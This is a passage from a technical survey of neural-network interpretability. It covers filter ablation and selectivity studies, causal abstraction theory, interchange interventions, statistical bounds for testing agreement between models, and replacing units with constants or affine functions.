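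They then set filters to zero one at a time in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, and did the same with the neurons of a small network for handwritten digits. For the digits, selectivity and the damage from removal had a rank correlation of only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Pooling the layers can produce a negative correlation by itself, since selectivity rises with depth and the damage from removal falls. But within individual layers, Morcos and colleagues still found the negative relationship in the early layers and no relationship in the later ones. They warned that studying highly selective filters may give a misleading picture of a network.

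They also found a use for ablation that doesn't require ranking filters. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with 96 hyperparameter settings, removed more and more filters from each, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. This area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Unlike the comparison Narendra and colleagues hoped for, this method requires a trained network for every setting.

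### Small overall effects, large effects on single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou and colleagues repeated the test and recorded the accuracy on each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an older design with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. A filter in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it had these effects:

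| Images | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 365 classes | −0.2 points |
| Bedroom | −15 points |
| Youth hostel | −23 points |

Each class contributes 1/365 of the overall accuracy, so the loss on youth hostels lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half the filters in that layer, removing the filter lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Chance alone would make the largest of 365 changes look big, but not this big. If removing a filter switched answers between right and wrong on a random 5% of the images, each class's accuracy would vary by about 1.6 points, given 200 test images per class. The largest drop among the 365 classes would then be around 5 points.

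Zhou and colleagues also compared filters with random mixtures of filters. They rotated a layer's outputs at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the result back. This lowered accuracy on individual classes less than removing a filter did. In this network, the filters therefore separated the classes better than arbitrary combinations did, although Harradon and colleagues had argued that a network's own activations have no special status.

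Removing filters in groups had larger effects. A class lost about 28 points when the five filters whose removal hurt it most were removed together, and more than 40 when ten were. Removing random filters made almost no difference. Later work found the same pattern. *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that disabled the 31 to 44 most important of 512 filters for a class. The network then missed many more images of that class, but its overall accuracy fell by only 2% to 3%. Disabling the same number of random filters had a negligible effect.

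Selectivity predicts these class-specific losses better than it predicts overall losses, but still not well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) gives a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between a filter's selectivity and its largest loss on any class. Some highly selective filters were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The class with the largest loss is also not always the one the filter responds to most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the worst-affected class from a filter's responses. In networks it had not seen, the model was right for about 39% of filters, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

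Redundancy among filters may also make selectivity look less useful than it is. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result when they removed units one at a time, but when they removed many units together, the results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

### Whether networks need selective filters

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation tests only a network whose training assumed that the filter would be there. To find out whether a network needs to learn selective filters at all, they changed the training objective to

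loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity raised a ResNet18's accuracy by more than 2 points. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce the average selectivity of a ResNet20 by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from individual filters to combinations of filters, and found that it had fallen there too.

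This is consistent with the results for AlexNet, because one trained network may depend on its bed filter to recognise bedrooms while another recognises them equally well without one. Similarly, the effect of ablating a filter can differ depending on whether the remaining weights are frozen or retrained.

### Filters that match visual concepts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined ablation with a test of what each filter responds to. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image positions with the strongest 1% of responses. A separate network marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The match between a filter and a concept is the intersection over union:

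IoU = (positions marked for both) / (positions marked for either).

The summary of the matches includes filters with an IoU of at least 4%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because each filter marks only 1% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of positions, even a filter whose marks all fall on the concept has an IoU of only 20%. The layer's filters matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the training labels were only for scenes.

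Bau and colleagues ranked the filters by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell a given class from all others. They ranked the filters on training images and tested on separate ones. For ski resorts, the four top-ranked filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Filters removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
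| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network can therefore hardly recognise ski resorts without these 20 filters, which are almost enough on their own. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 filters reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by overall accuracy, so their top 20 had a much broader effect. Bau and colleagues also measured all classes, which rules out general damage, whereas Ahmad and colleagues' masking experiment could not rule it out.

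Filters that ranked in the top four for many classes tended to match a concept better than filters important to one class or none, but the relationship was loose. A top-ranked filter for a particular class may therefore not match any concept that is easy to name.

### Importance, meaning and computation

A ranking shows how much removing a filter reduces performance, for a given class and intervention. Calling a filter a "snow detector" is a claim about what makes it respond, which the ranking does not measure. A filter that responds to snow in the test photographs could also respond to white walls, and removing it would still reduce performance on ski resorts.

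Such names need to be tested on new images. Bau and colleagues did this for filter 150, which matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9%. On ImageNet, a simple threshold on the filter's response separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. This supports the name on a second dataset, but it does not show how important the filter would be to a classifier of those images, because nobody removed the filter in that test.

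Effects of single removals also leave open how the network combines its filters. Suppose a snow filter outputs a, a mountain filter outputs b, and both outputs are 1 on a photograph of a ski resort. Compare two possible equations for the class score:

| Filters on | Y := ab | Y := a + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Snow only | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

Removing either the snow filter or the mountain filter alone lowers the score by 1, whether the equation multiplies or adds their outputs, so both equations give the same ranking. But snow affects the product only when there are mountains, while it always adds the same amount to the sum. Telling the equations apart requires removing both filters together or reading the network's weights.

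### Amplifying filters instead of removing them

Filters can also rank differently when the experimenter strengthens them. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested both interventions on a small CIFAR-10 network with 224 filters. They had built a searchable database of statistics about each filter and wanted to know whether the filters it returned for a class influenced that class.

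In the amplification test, they took an image of one class, chose eight filters associated with another, and multiplied those filters' feature maps by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target class and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. There are 90 ordered pairs of classes, which gives 270 trials:

| Filters amplified | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Filters that respond most to the target class | 76.3% |
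| Filters chosen by selectivity alone | 58.9% |
| Random filters (average of three draws) | 6.7% |

The first rule works better because a filter can respond to several classes. One filter in the last convolutional layer responded strongly to dogs and weakly to cats. When asked to turn a dog into a cat, early versions of the method sometimes amplified such filters, which made the network more confident that the image showed a dog.

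The comparison with random filters shows that large multipliers alone do not produce the chosen class. But the multipliers take the network far outside its normal activity. For example, one first-layer filter has average responses between 0 and 0.31, so multiplying by 30 could raise its average to 9.3. The recommended starting multiplier in the database is 1.5. At 10, the weakest setting tested, 44% of trials succeeded. The results show that the chosen filters can push the network towards a class, but not that ordinary changes in their responses decide its predictions. The 270 trials also provide less evidence than tests of 270 different pairs would, because they use the same 90 pairs at three strengths.

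The ablation test stays closer to normal operation. Chouman and colleagues took images that the network classified correctly and set the eight filters chosen for the class to zero. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, from 100% to 61.7%, compared with 3.6 points for eight random filters. The gap between chosen and random filters was 11.2 points with three filters removed and 25.3 with five. They report using 100 images per class in one place and 1,000 in another. The figure of 100 is more likely, because CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class and the network would have had to classify all of them correctly.

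The random filters are a useful but imperfect baseline. A filter chosen for its response to deer is probably more active on pictures of deer than a random filter, so setting it to zero disturbs the network more. Kousar and Zia's shuffled control would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the disturbance.

The chosen filters clearly mattered more than random ones for every class except deer, where the gap was only 4.7 points, or about five images in 100. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to the network spreading its response to deer over 24 selective filters, without a few that stand out. But the other classes have 29 to 57 such filters, so removing eight should affect deer more, if anything, unless the deer filters are unusually interchangeable.

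In the amplification test, deer were among the easiest targets. The class therefore looks highly dependent on its filters when they are amplified, but almost independent of them when they are removed. One possible explanation is that this network tends to predict "deer" when the evidence is weak. It would then still classify deer correctly without the deer filters, and would switch to "deer" easily when the evidence for another class was disrupted. One could test this by turning off random filters and counting how often the network classifies images of other animals as deer.

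### Do the same filters matter on other images?

For each image, CausAdv, Debbi's detector of adversarial examples, lists the effect of removing each last-layer filter. These lists provide evidence about how a ranking varies between images. Debbi chose a prototype for each class, the image that the network classified most confidently, and compared other images' lists with the prototype's.

On CIFAR-10, the filter rankings were fairly consistent within a class. For 8,986 of 10,000 unaltered test images, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the prototype's. On ImageNet, the predicted class was among the five best-matching prototypes for 4,211 of 6,000 unaltered images. Only 1,400 of the 6,000 passed a stricter test, which compared an image's three most important filters with its prototype's top ten. The most important filters may therefore differ between images of the same class.

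CausAdv treats a poor match as a sign of an attack. Its performance on the two datasets was:

| Dataset | Altered images flagged, depending on the attack | Unaltered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66% to 100% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% to 88% | 10.1% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If 100 of 10,000 ImageNet photographs were adversarial and the detector caught 85 of them, it would also flag about 2,950 ordinary photographs, so fewer than 3% of the flagged photographs would be adversarial.

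CausAdv flagged many CIFAR-10 images that had not fooled the network. One attack succeeded on only 1,049 of 10,000 images, but CausAdv flagged 8,414. It therefore detects altered pixels more than wrong answers. This also means altering an image can change which filters matter even when the network's answer stays the same.

### Following a visual cue through the layers

Filter ablation removes one feature map at every position in the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, instead change all the feature maps at selected positions to find out how deep in the network a visual cue can still be removed at the position where it entered.

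They used two datasets with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, the background of land or water usually matches the type of bird, and in UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. For each image x, they made a version without the cue q and ran both through the network. At layer l, they replaced the activations at the cue's positions with those from the other run, then let the network finish. The withdrawability of the cue at that layer is

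W = (z(x) − z_l) / (z(x) − z(x without q)),

where z is the score of the originally predicted class and z_l is that score after the replacement. Suppose the score is 10 with the cue and 6 without it. If a replacement in an early layer lowers it to 6.4, W is 0.9, so the intervention has undone nearly all of the cue's effect. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 9.6, W is 0.1.

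Wang and Lu call the depth at which W falls below a threshold and stays low for several layers "lock-in". It typically occurred a little past the middle of the network:

| Dataset and network | Median depth of lock-in | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 61% | 54–69% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 57% | 50–65% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 66% | 57–75% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 62% | 54–71% |

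By lock-in, information about the cue has spread to other positions, so replacing the original ones no longer removes it. The classifier may therefore still be using the cue. In 80% to 89% of cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread before W fell.

A ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. For these maps, W is therefore exactly the share of the cue's effect that the replaced positions carry. If W is 0.1, the other positions carry the remaining 90%. In Waterbirds, the cue is the background and the other positions show the bird, so a heatmap that highlights the bird in the last layer could be highlighting information about the water behind it.

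The depth of an intervention also affects how well it repairs mistakes. Wang and Lu trained a small additional network to fill in the positions of a misleading cue as if the cue were absent, using only the original image and a mask of the cue. They measured accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Averaged over the two architectures, the repair raised this accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8% when the layer was chosen separately for each image, and to 91.4% when the best single layer was used for all images. On UrbanCars, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 77.3% and 73.9%, respectively. Someone must specify the cue and mark its position, so the method can only correct shortcuts that are already known.

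## When a smaller causal model is a valid abstraction of the network

Narendra and colleagues rank filters using a fitted model, so the ranking applies to VGG19 only if the model and the network respond to interventions in the same way. Causality researchers have studied this requirement for any detailed causal model and a simpler model of the same system. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising the detailed model first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simpler one.

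### Two routes to the same answer

Comparing the models takes two translations. The state map τ turns the network's activations into values for the smaller model's variables, and the intervention map ω turns a change to the network into a change to the smaller model. For an image u and an intervention i, the condition is

τ(N(u, i)) = S(u, ω(i)),

where N(u, i) lists the network's activations on that image after the intervention, and S(u, ω(i)) lists the smaller model's values after the corresponding intervention.

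Suppose two units W₁ and W₂ feed two later units, Z₁ := W₁ + 2W₂ and Z₂ := 2W₁ + W₂. A smaller model keeps only the averages of each pair, W̄ and Z̄, with the equation Z̄ := 3W̄. If a researcher sets W₁ to 2 and W₂ to 0, the later units output 2 and 4, which average 3. The smaller model also gives 3, because W̄ is 1. Setting W₁ to 0 and W₂ to 2 again gives 3 in both models.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) proves that averaging works for linear models like this one if every W has the same total effect on the Z's, which is 3 here. If W₂ entered Z₂ with a weight of 5, the first intervention would still give an average of 3, but the second would give 7. W̄ is 1 under both interventions, so no equation in W̄ alone could produce both results.

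The proof covers only interventions that set all the W's together, all the Z's together, or both. If only W₁ is set, the average still varies with W₂, so this intervention has no counterpart in the smaller model. Whether an abstraction is valid therefore depends on which interventions it has to cover.

### From exact transformations to approximate abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues call a smaller model that meets the condition an exact transformation. They also require ω to preserve order, which means that adding to an intervention in the detailed model must correspond to adding to its counterpart in the smaller one. In one of their counterexamples, X₁ is always 1 and the smaller model keeps only the sum Y₁ = X₁ + X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 then corresponds to setting Y₁ to 1, while setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 corresponds to setting Y₁ to 0. This violates the requirement because the second intervention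 adds to the first in the detailed model, but their counterparts in the smaller model set Y₁ to different values.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider this definition too loose. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models each have one possible input, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. A suitable state map makes each model an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise describes a smaller model that still meets the definition after one of its causal arrows is removed, and points out that allowing only a few interventions puts only weak constraints on how two models relate.

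Part of the problem is that researchers can choose ω freely, so Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ. They take every state of the network that is compatible with an intervention and apply τ to each. If the results are exactly the states of the smaller model in which certain variables have certain values, the corresponding intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no counterpart. Their definitions become stricter step by step:

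| Relation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two routes agree for a given distribution of inputs and a given list of interventions |
| τ-abstraction | The routes agree for every input, ω follows from τ, and every state of the smaller model matches some state of the detailed one |
| Strong abstraction | In addition, every intervention on the smaller model has a counterpart |
| Constructive abstraction | In addition, each variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables |

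A model of filter norms has the form of a constructive abstraction, since each group is one feature map and the summary function φ turns it into a number. This grouping is useful because it shows where each variable of the smaller model is located in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an exact transformation alone does not do this. However, this form does not guarantee that the two routes agree.

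A smaller model rarely agrees exactly with the detailed one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore extends the theory to abstractions that are only approximately right. It gives the example of El Niño, a climate pattern that researchers have modelled with two variables instead of wind speeds and sea temperatures at every point of a grid. The simple model predicts the real outcomes only roughly, as the ideal gas law does for real gases.

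A ranking of filters can be correct even if the fitted model's predicted accuracy drops are slightly wrong. If every predicted drop is within 0.5 percentage points of the drop in the network, the model correctly orders any two filters whose predicted drops differ by more than 1 point. It may misorder filters whose predicted drops are closer than that. Nobody can apply this rule to Narendra and colleagues' ranking without the accuracy drops behind it.

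### Ambiguous interventions on a filter's norm

The rule for deriving ω shows which changes to a feature map a model of norms can represent. Setting the whole map to zero corresponds to setting the norm to 0. But if an experimenter sets a single entry to 3, the norm can be 3 or anything higher, depending on the other entries. No intervention in the smaller model restricts the norm to values of at least 3, so this change has no counterpart.

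Setting a single entry to 0 causes a different problem. The other entries can still produce any norm, so the rule pairs this change with doing nothing, even though zeroing the entry may alter the network's output. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example from physics, in which a model describes an object by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the object's mass still allows every combination of the two energies, so the rule pairs that with doing nothing too. They solve this by leaving such interventions off the list.

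Setting a norm to 5 is ambiguous because the diagonal and corner maps from the earlier example both have norm 5 but lead to different outputs in the next layer. The smaller model has only one intervention for both, so its prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines illustrated the same problem with cholesterol. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Suppose a risk score equals 2 × LDL − HDL. A diet that raises total cholesterol by 10 then adds 20 points if it raises only LDL, but subtracts 10 if it raises only HDL. "Raise total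 cholesterol by 10" does not specify which type to raise. Rubenstein and colleagues interpret ambiguous manipulations in general as the result of a transformation that is not exact.

One solution is to choose a specific change to the network for each change to the smaller model. Asiaee defines ω in this direction, from the smaller model to the network, and treats the choice of network change as part of the abstraction being tested. For example, a researcher could define "set the norm to 5" as rescaling the image's own feature map until its norm is 5. The prediction is then testable, but it applies only to rescaling.

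Many feature maps can share the same value of a summary φ, but this ambiguity is harmless if they all have the same effect. In a ResNet, the class scores depend on each of the last feature maps only through its average. If φ is the average, many maps have φ = 5, but swapping one for another doesn't change the scores. Maps with the same norm can give different scores, so the norm is a poor summary of these maps. In a dense layer with a ReLU, each neuron outputs a single non-negative number, which equals its norm, so the norm loses no information.

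### Why switching a filter off can still fail

Switching a filter off is unambiguous because setting its norm to zero fixes every entry of its map, but the condition also covers what happens afterwards. In the earlier example with filters A, B and C, switching B off leaves C's output at 7 on images where A has the diagonal map and at 0 on the rest. A's norm is 5 and B's is 0 in both cases, so the smaller model predicts the same output for C in both and is wrong on some images.

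A model of norms is generally valid only if each filter's norm depends on its parents' norms alone. If a norm also depends on the pattern in a parent's map, the model can wrongly predict the effect of switching off any filter, even one unrelated to that pattern.

Giving C an extra input that records which pattern A has on the image would fix this example. The formal definition of abstraction allows such inputs, because the image can also determine exogenous values in the smaller model. But Narendra and colleagues' equations use only norms. And with enough information about the image, the extra inputs could already contain most of what the network computes, so the smaller model would no longer explain much.

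### Interchange interventions

Checking the condition for every possible intervention is impossible in a large network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues made the check practical by testing interventions that take their values from other inputs. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a source input, records an internal value, and inserts it into the run on a base input. The researcher then makes the matching replacement in the smaller model and compares the two models' answers.

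The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S₁, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the third. For the base input (1, 3, 5), S₁ is 4 and the answer is 9. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S₁ is 9 and the answer is 15. Inserting the source's S₁ into the base run should give 9 + 5 = 14. If replacing a hidden value in the base run with its value from the source run also gives 14, that is evidence that the hidden value plays the role of S₁.

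Suppose that the network actually stores the first number in one hidden unit and the sum of the other two in a second unit. It adds perfectly, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish it from the hypothesis. A researcher who believes that the first unit holds S₁ could use three inputs, P = (1, 3, 5), Q = (4, 5, 6) and R = (2, 3, 7), and test every pair:

| Base | Source | Smaller model | Network | Same answer |
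|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 14 | 12 | No |
| P | R | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Q | P | 10 | 12 | No |
| Q | R | 11 | 13 | No |
| R | P | 11 | 11 | Yes |
| R | Q | 16 | 14 | No |

The interchange-intervention accuracy is 2/6, or 33%, although the network's ordinary accuracy is 100%. The two successes occur only because P and R have the same second number, so a wrong hypothesis can look right if the chosen inputs happen to share values.

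The same test would show how a model of filter norms can fail. If filter A has the diagonal map on the base image and the corner map on the source image, both norms are 5, so the swap changes nothing in the fitted model. In the network, however, the swap reduces filter C's output from 7 to 0.

A model tested with interchange interventions still needs a separate test in which filters are switched off. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that perfect agreement under interchange amounts to a constructive abstraction limited to combinations of values that inputs produce. If a filter never outputs an all-zero map on any image, no interchange intervention switches it off. A fitted model could therefore pass every interchange test and still rank filters wrongly by the effect of zeroing them.

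### Flexible state maps

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so that no single neuron or filter matches it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which looks for a combination of neurons that does. The method learns a rotation of a layer's activations, replaces some of the base run's rotated coordinates with the source run's, and rotates the result back. Suppose the concept is the sum of two activations, which are (3, 1) in the base run and (1, 5) in the source run. Replacing the base's sum of 4 with the source's 6, while keeping the base's difference of 2, gives (4, 2), and neither of these activations appears in either run.

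The search keeps both models fixed and trains only the rotation, with the aim of making their answers match. This raises the question of how much of the agreement comes from the network and how much from the learned map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Their definition considers interventions that take their values from inputs, as interchange interventions do, and their proof assumes that:

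- the possible inputs form a countable set, as digital images do;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how such a result is possible. If activations identify the input exactly, a flexible enough map can recover everything the algorithm would compute from that input. If each output has at least one activation that produces it, the map can also insert an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

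Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps even for networks that cannot do the task. In one experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. With the most flexible map, a network with random, untrained weights reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. In another experiment, Pythia language models had to complete sentences with the right name. Untrained models of every size reached 100% on the same measure, including the two smallest sizes, which do not learn the task even when fully trained.

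Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a map or that the map will work on new inputs. One hypothesis stayed at about 50% with every type of map they trained, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps. But their successful maps did work on held-out tests, so testing on new inputs does not remove the objection.

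The most direct reply to the objection is to fix the map before the test. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) does this for networks with some units removed, using a state map that keeps only the values of the remaining units. Narendra and colleagues also fix φ in advance, so the objection doesn't apply to their model of filter norms. That model can fail the test because φ can't be adjusted to make it pass.

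A less strict reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' results offer some support for this. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only by the end of training, roughly as the model learned to do the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also connect unrelated features. For example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing linear maps other than rotations may therefore reveal real variables that a rotation would miss, but it also increases the risk of finding false ones.

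A researcher who needs a learned map can therefore train the same type of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores 95% and the trained network scores 97%, nearly all of the agreement could come from the map.

### How many interventions a claim needs

Agreement on ordinary images is weak evidence of agreement under intervention. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on 60,000 images of coloured digits whose ink hue tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases.

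To estimate how often a smaller model and a network agree under intervention, a researcher can draw images and interventions at random and count the matches. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee rearranges the margin of error given earlier, known as Hoeffding's bound, to find how many tests this takes. For a margin of ε, the number must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of 0.02 at 95% confidence takes 3.69/0.0008, or about 4,600 interventions. Halving the margin to 0.01 takes four times as many, about 18,400.

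Average agreement across filters can hide complete failures on individual ones. In a layer of 512 filters, a fitted model that agrees with the network in 98% of tests on randomly chosen filters could still be wrong in every test of ten of them. A ranking needs a reliable result for each filter, and estimating agreement to within 0.02 for all 512 filters at once takes about 12,400 tests per filter, or 6.4 million in total.

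Methods that account for variation in the results can need far fewer tests. Asiaee also uses confidence intervals based on betting. For each possible value of the true rate, an imaginary gambler bets against that value as the results come in. If the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold, the method rules the value out at 95% confidence. When nearly all tests give the same result, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values. In an experiment with a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee reduced one layer from 512 units to 256. Showing that the reduced network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time took 93 tests with betting and 1,219 with a version of Hoeffding's bound that lets the researcher stop at any time. Showing at least 95% agreement took 342 tests with betting and 9,849 with the Hoeffding bound.

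The agreement rate applies only to the stated mix of images and interventions. For the same reduced network, Asiaee swapped each of the 256 units between two images with a fixed probability. Agreement was 98.4% when the probability was 10%, which swaps about 26 units at a time, but fell to 55.9% when it was 50%. Measuring agreement when a single filter is off therefore requires a test that turns off one filter at a time.

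Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that are likely to fail. This biases a simple average, but weighting the results corrects the bias. For example, if the sampler chooses an intervention twice as often as the stated mix would, each result from that intervention counts half. In Asiaee's experiments, concentrating on likely failures did not confirm high agreement any faster, and in one case it doubled the number of tests.

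Khanzadeh and colleagues choose interventions more selectively. They start with a set of candidate models, apply an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, and discard those that predict the wrong one. They repeat this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention. On the coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The predictions are guaranteed to match the network's behaviour only if the true abstraction was among the candidates. If the network bypasses a unit that every candidate depends on, the guarantee can fail undetected. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of such cases, so a random check is worthwhile even after careful selection.

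### Assumptions of a filter-level model and how to test them

A fitted model of filter norms rests on the following assumptions. An experimenter with access to the network can test each one.

- The graph contains every direct connection. Hold all of a filter's listed parents at their normal feature maps, change other filters in earlier layers, and check that the filter's own map stays the same. ResNet32 would fail this test if the graph omits its shortcuts.
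- Later layers use nothing about a feature map except its norm. Shuffling the entries of a map, as Fan and colleagues did in VGG-16, should then leave later norms and the class scores unchanged.
- Each value of a norm stands for one definite change to the network. This is true of zero. For any other value, state the rule that selects the feature map, then see whether a different rule gives the same results.
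- The equations remain accurate after interventions. Switch off combinations of filters that played no part in the fitting, and compare the predicted norms with the measured ones.
- No hidden factor affects several filters at once. On new images, correlated errors in the equations for different filters of a layer would point to such a factor.
- Errors stay small as they pass through the layers. Give the fitted model the real norms only at the layer of the ablated filter, let its equations compute everything after that, and count how often it chooses the same class as the network.
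- Zero is a suitable replacement value for the claim. If the claim is about how the network normally works, repeat the ranking in the network with the mean and with feature maps from other images.
- The tests resemble the cases of interest. Measure agreement again on a different set of images, and with one filter off as well as with many.

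## Replacing units to obtain a smaller causal model

A smaller causal model can reuse the network's own equations, which avoids fitting new ones to summaries. In *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification*, Asiaee (2026) keeps some of the units in one layer of a trained network and replaces each of the others with either a constant or an affine function of the kept units (a weighted sum plus a constant). A later version of the paper calls this method causal mechanism reduction.

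Every variable in the smaller model is then a unit of the network, so the model doesn't use a summary function φ, which would discard the pattern in a feature map. But it can predict the effect of removing a unit only if that unit has not been replaced. Asiaee's experiments replace units in the last hidden layer, where each unit outputs a single number.

### Folding a replacement into the next layer

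Suppose a unit in the next layer computes z = 3a₁ + 2a₂ + 1 before its non-linear function. If the constant 4 replaces a₂, then z = 3a₁ + 9. An engineer can therefore delete the second unit with all its weights and raise the bias from 1 to 9. For every input, the smaller network gives exactly the output that the original gives with a₂ held at 4. In general, the new biases are

b′ = b + cWⱼ,

where c is the constant and Wⱼ lists the outgoing weights of the deleted unit j. Affine replacements fold in the same way. With a₂ := 0.5a₁ + 1, the equation becomes z = 4a₁ + 3.

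The same step works for a convolutional filter if the constant is a uniform feature map. It does not work at the edges of the image in networks that pad their maps with zeros, because fewer of the next filter's weights are multiplied by the constant there.

Folding replaces a deleted unit's output with its mean instead of zero. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) delete the units whose outputs vary least and fold their means into the next layer's bias. They removed half the hidden units from the fully connected blocks of DeiT-Base, an ImageNet classifier with 81.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 66.4% with folding and to 26.0% without it. Without folding, the next layer loses each deleted unit's mean output as well as its variation.

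### What a replacement costs

Trying many constants for every unit would take many forward passes, so Asiaee approximates the change in the loss. Let a_s be the unit's output on image s, and let g_s and h_s be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that output. Replacing the unit with c changes its output by δ_s = c − a_s, and over n images the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ (1/n) Σ_s (g_s δ_s + ½ h_s δ_s²).

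If c is zero, the first term is minus the average of the output times its derivative, the same product that Molchanov and colleagues use in their fast estimate. The second term adds the curvature of the loss. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives the best constant:

c* = (Σ_s h_s a_s) / (Σ_s h_s) − (Σ_s g_s) / (Σ_s h_s).

The first part is a mean that gives more weight to images on which the loss is more sensitive to the unit. Suppose a unit outputs 0, 2 and 4 on three images, the curvatures are 1, 1 and 2, and the slopes g_s are zero. The ordinary mean is 2, but the best constant is (0 + 2 + 8)/4 = 2.5. Replacing the unit with 2.5 instead of 2 reduces the estimated increase in loss from 2 to 1.83. If the slopes added up to 1, the loss would tend to rise with the unit's output, and the best constant would drop to 2.25.

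The unit's importance is how much the loss increases when the best constant replaces it. If the slopes are zero and the curvature is the same everywhere, the best constant is the unit's mean and the increase is proportional to its variance. Variance-based pruning is therefore a special case that assumes the loss is equally sensitive to every unit.

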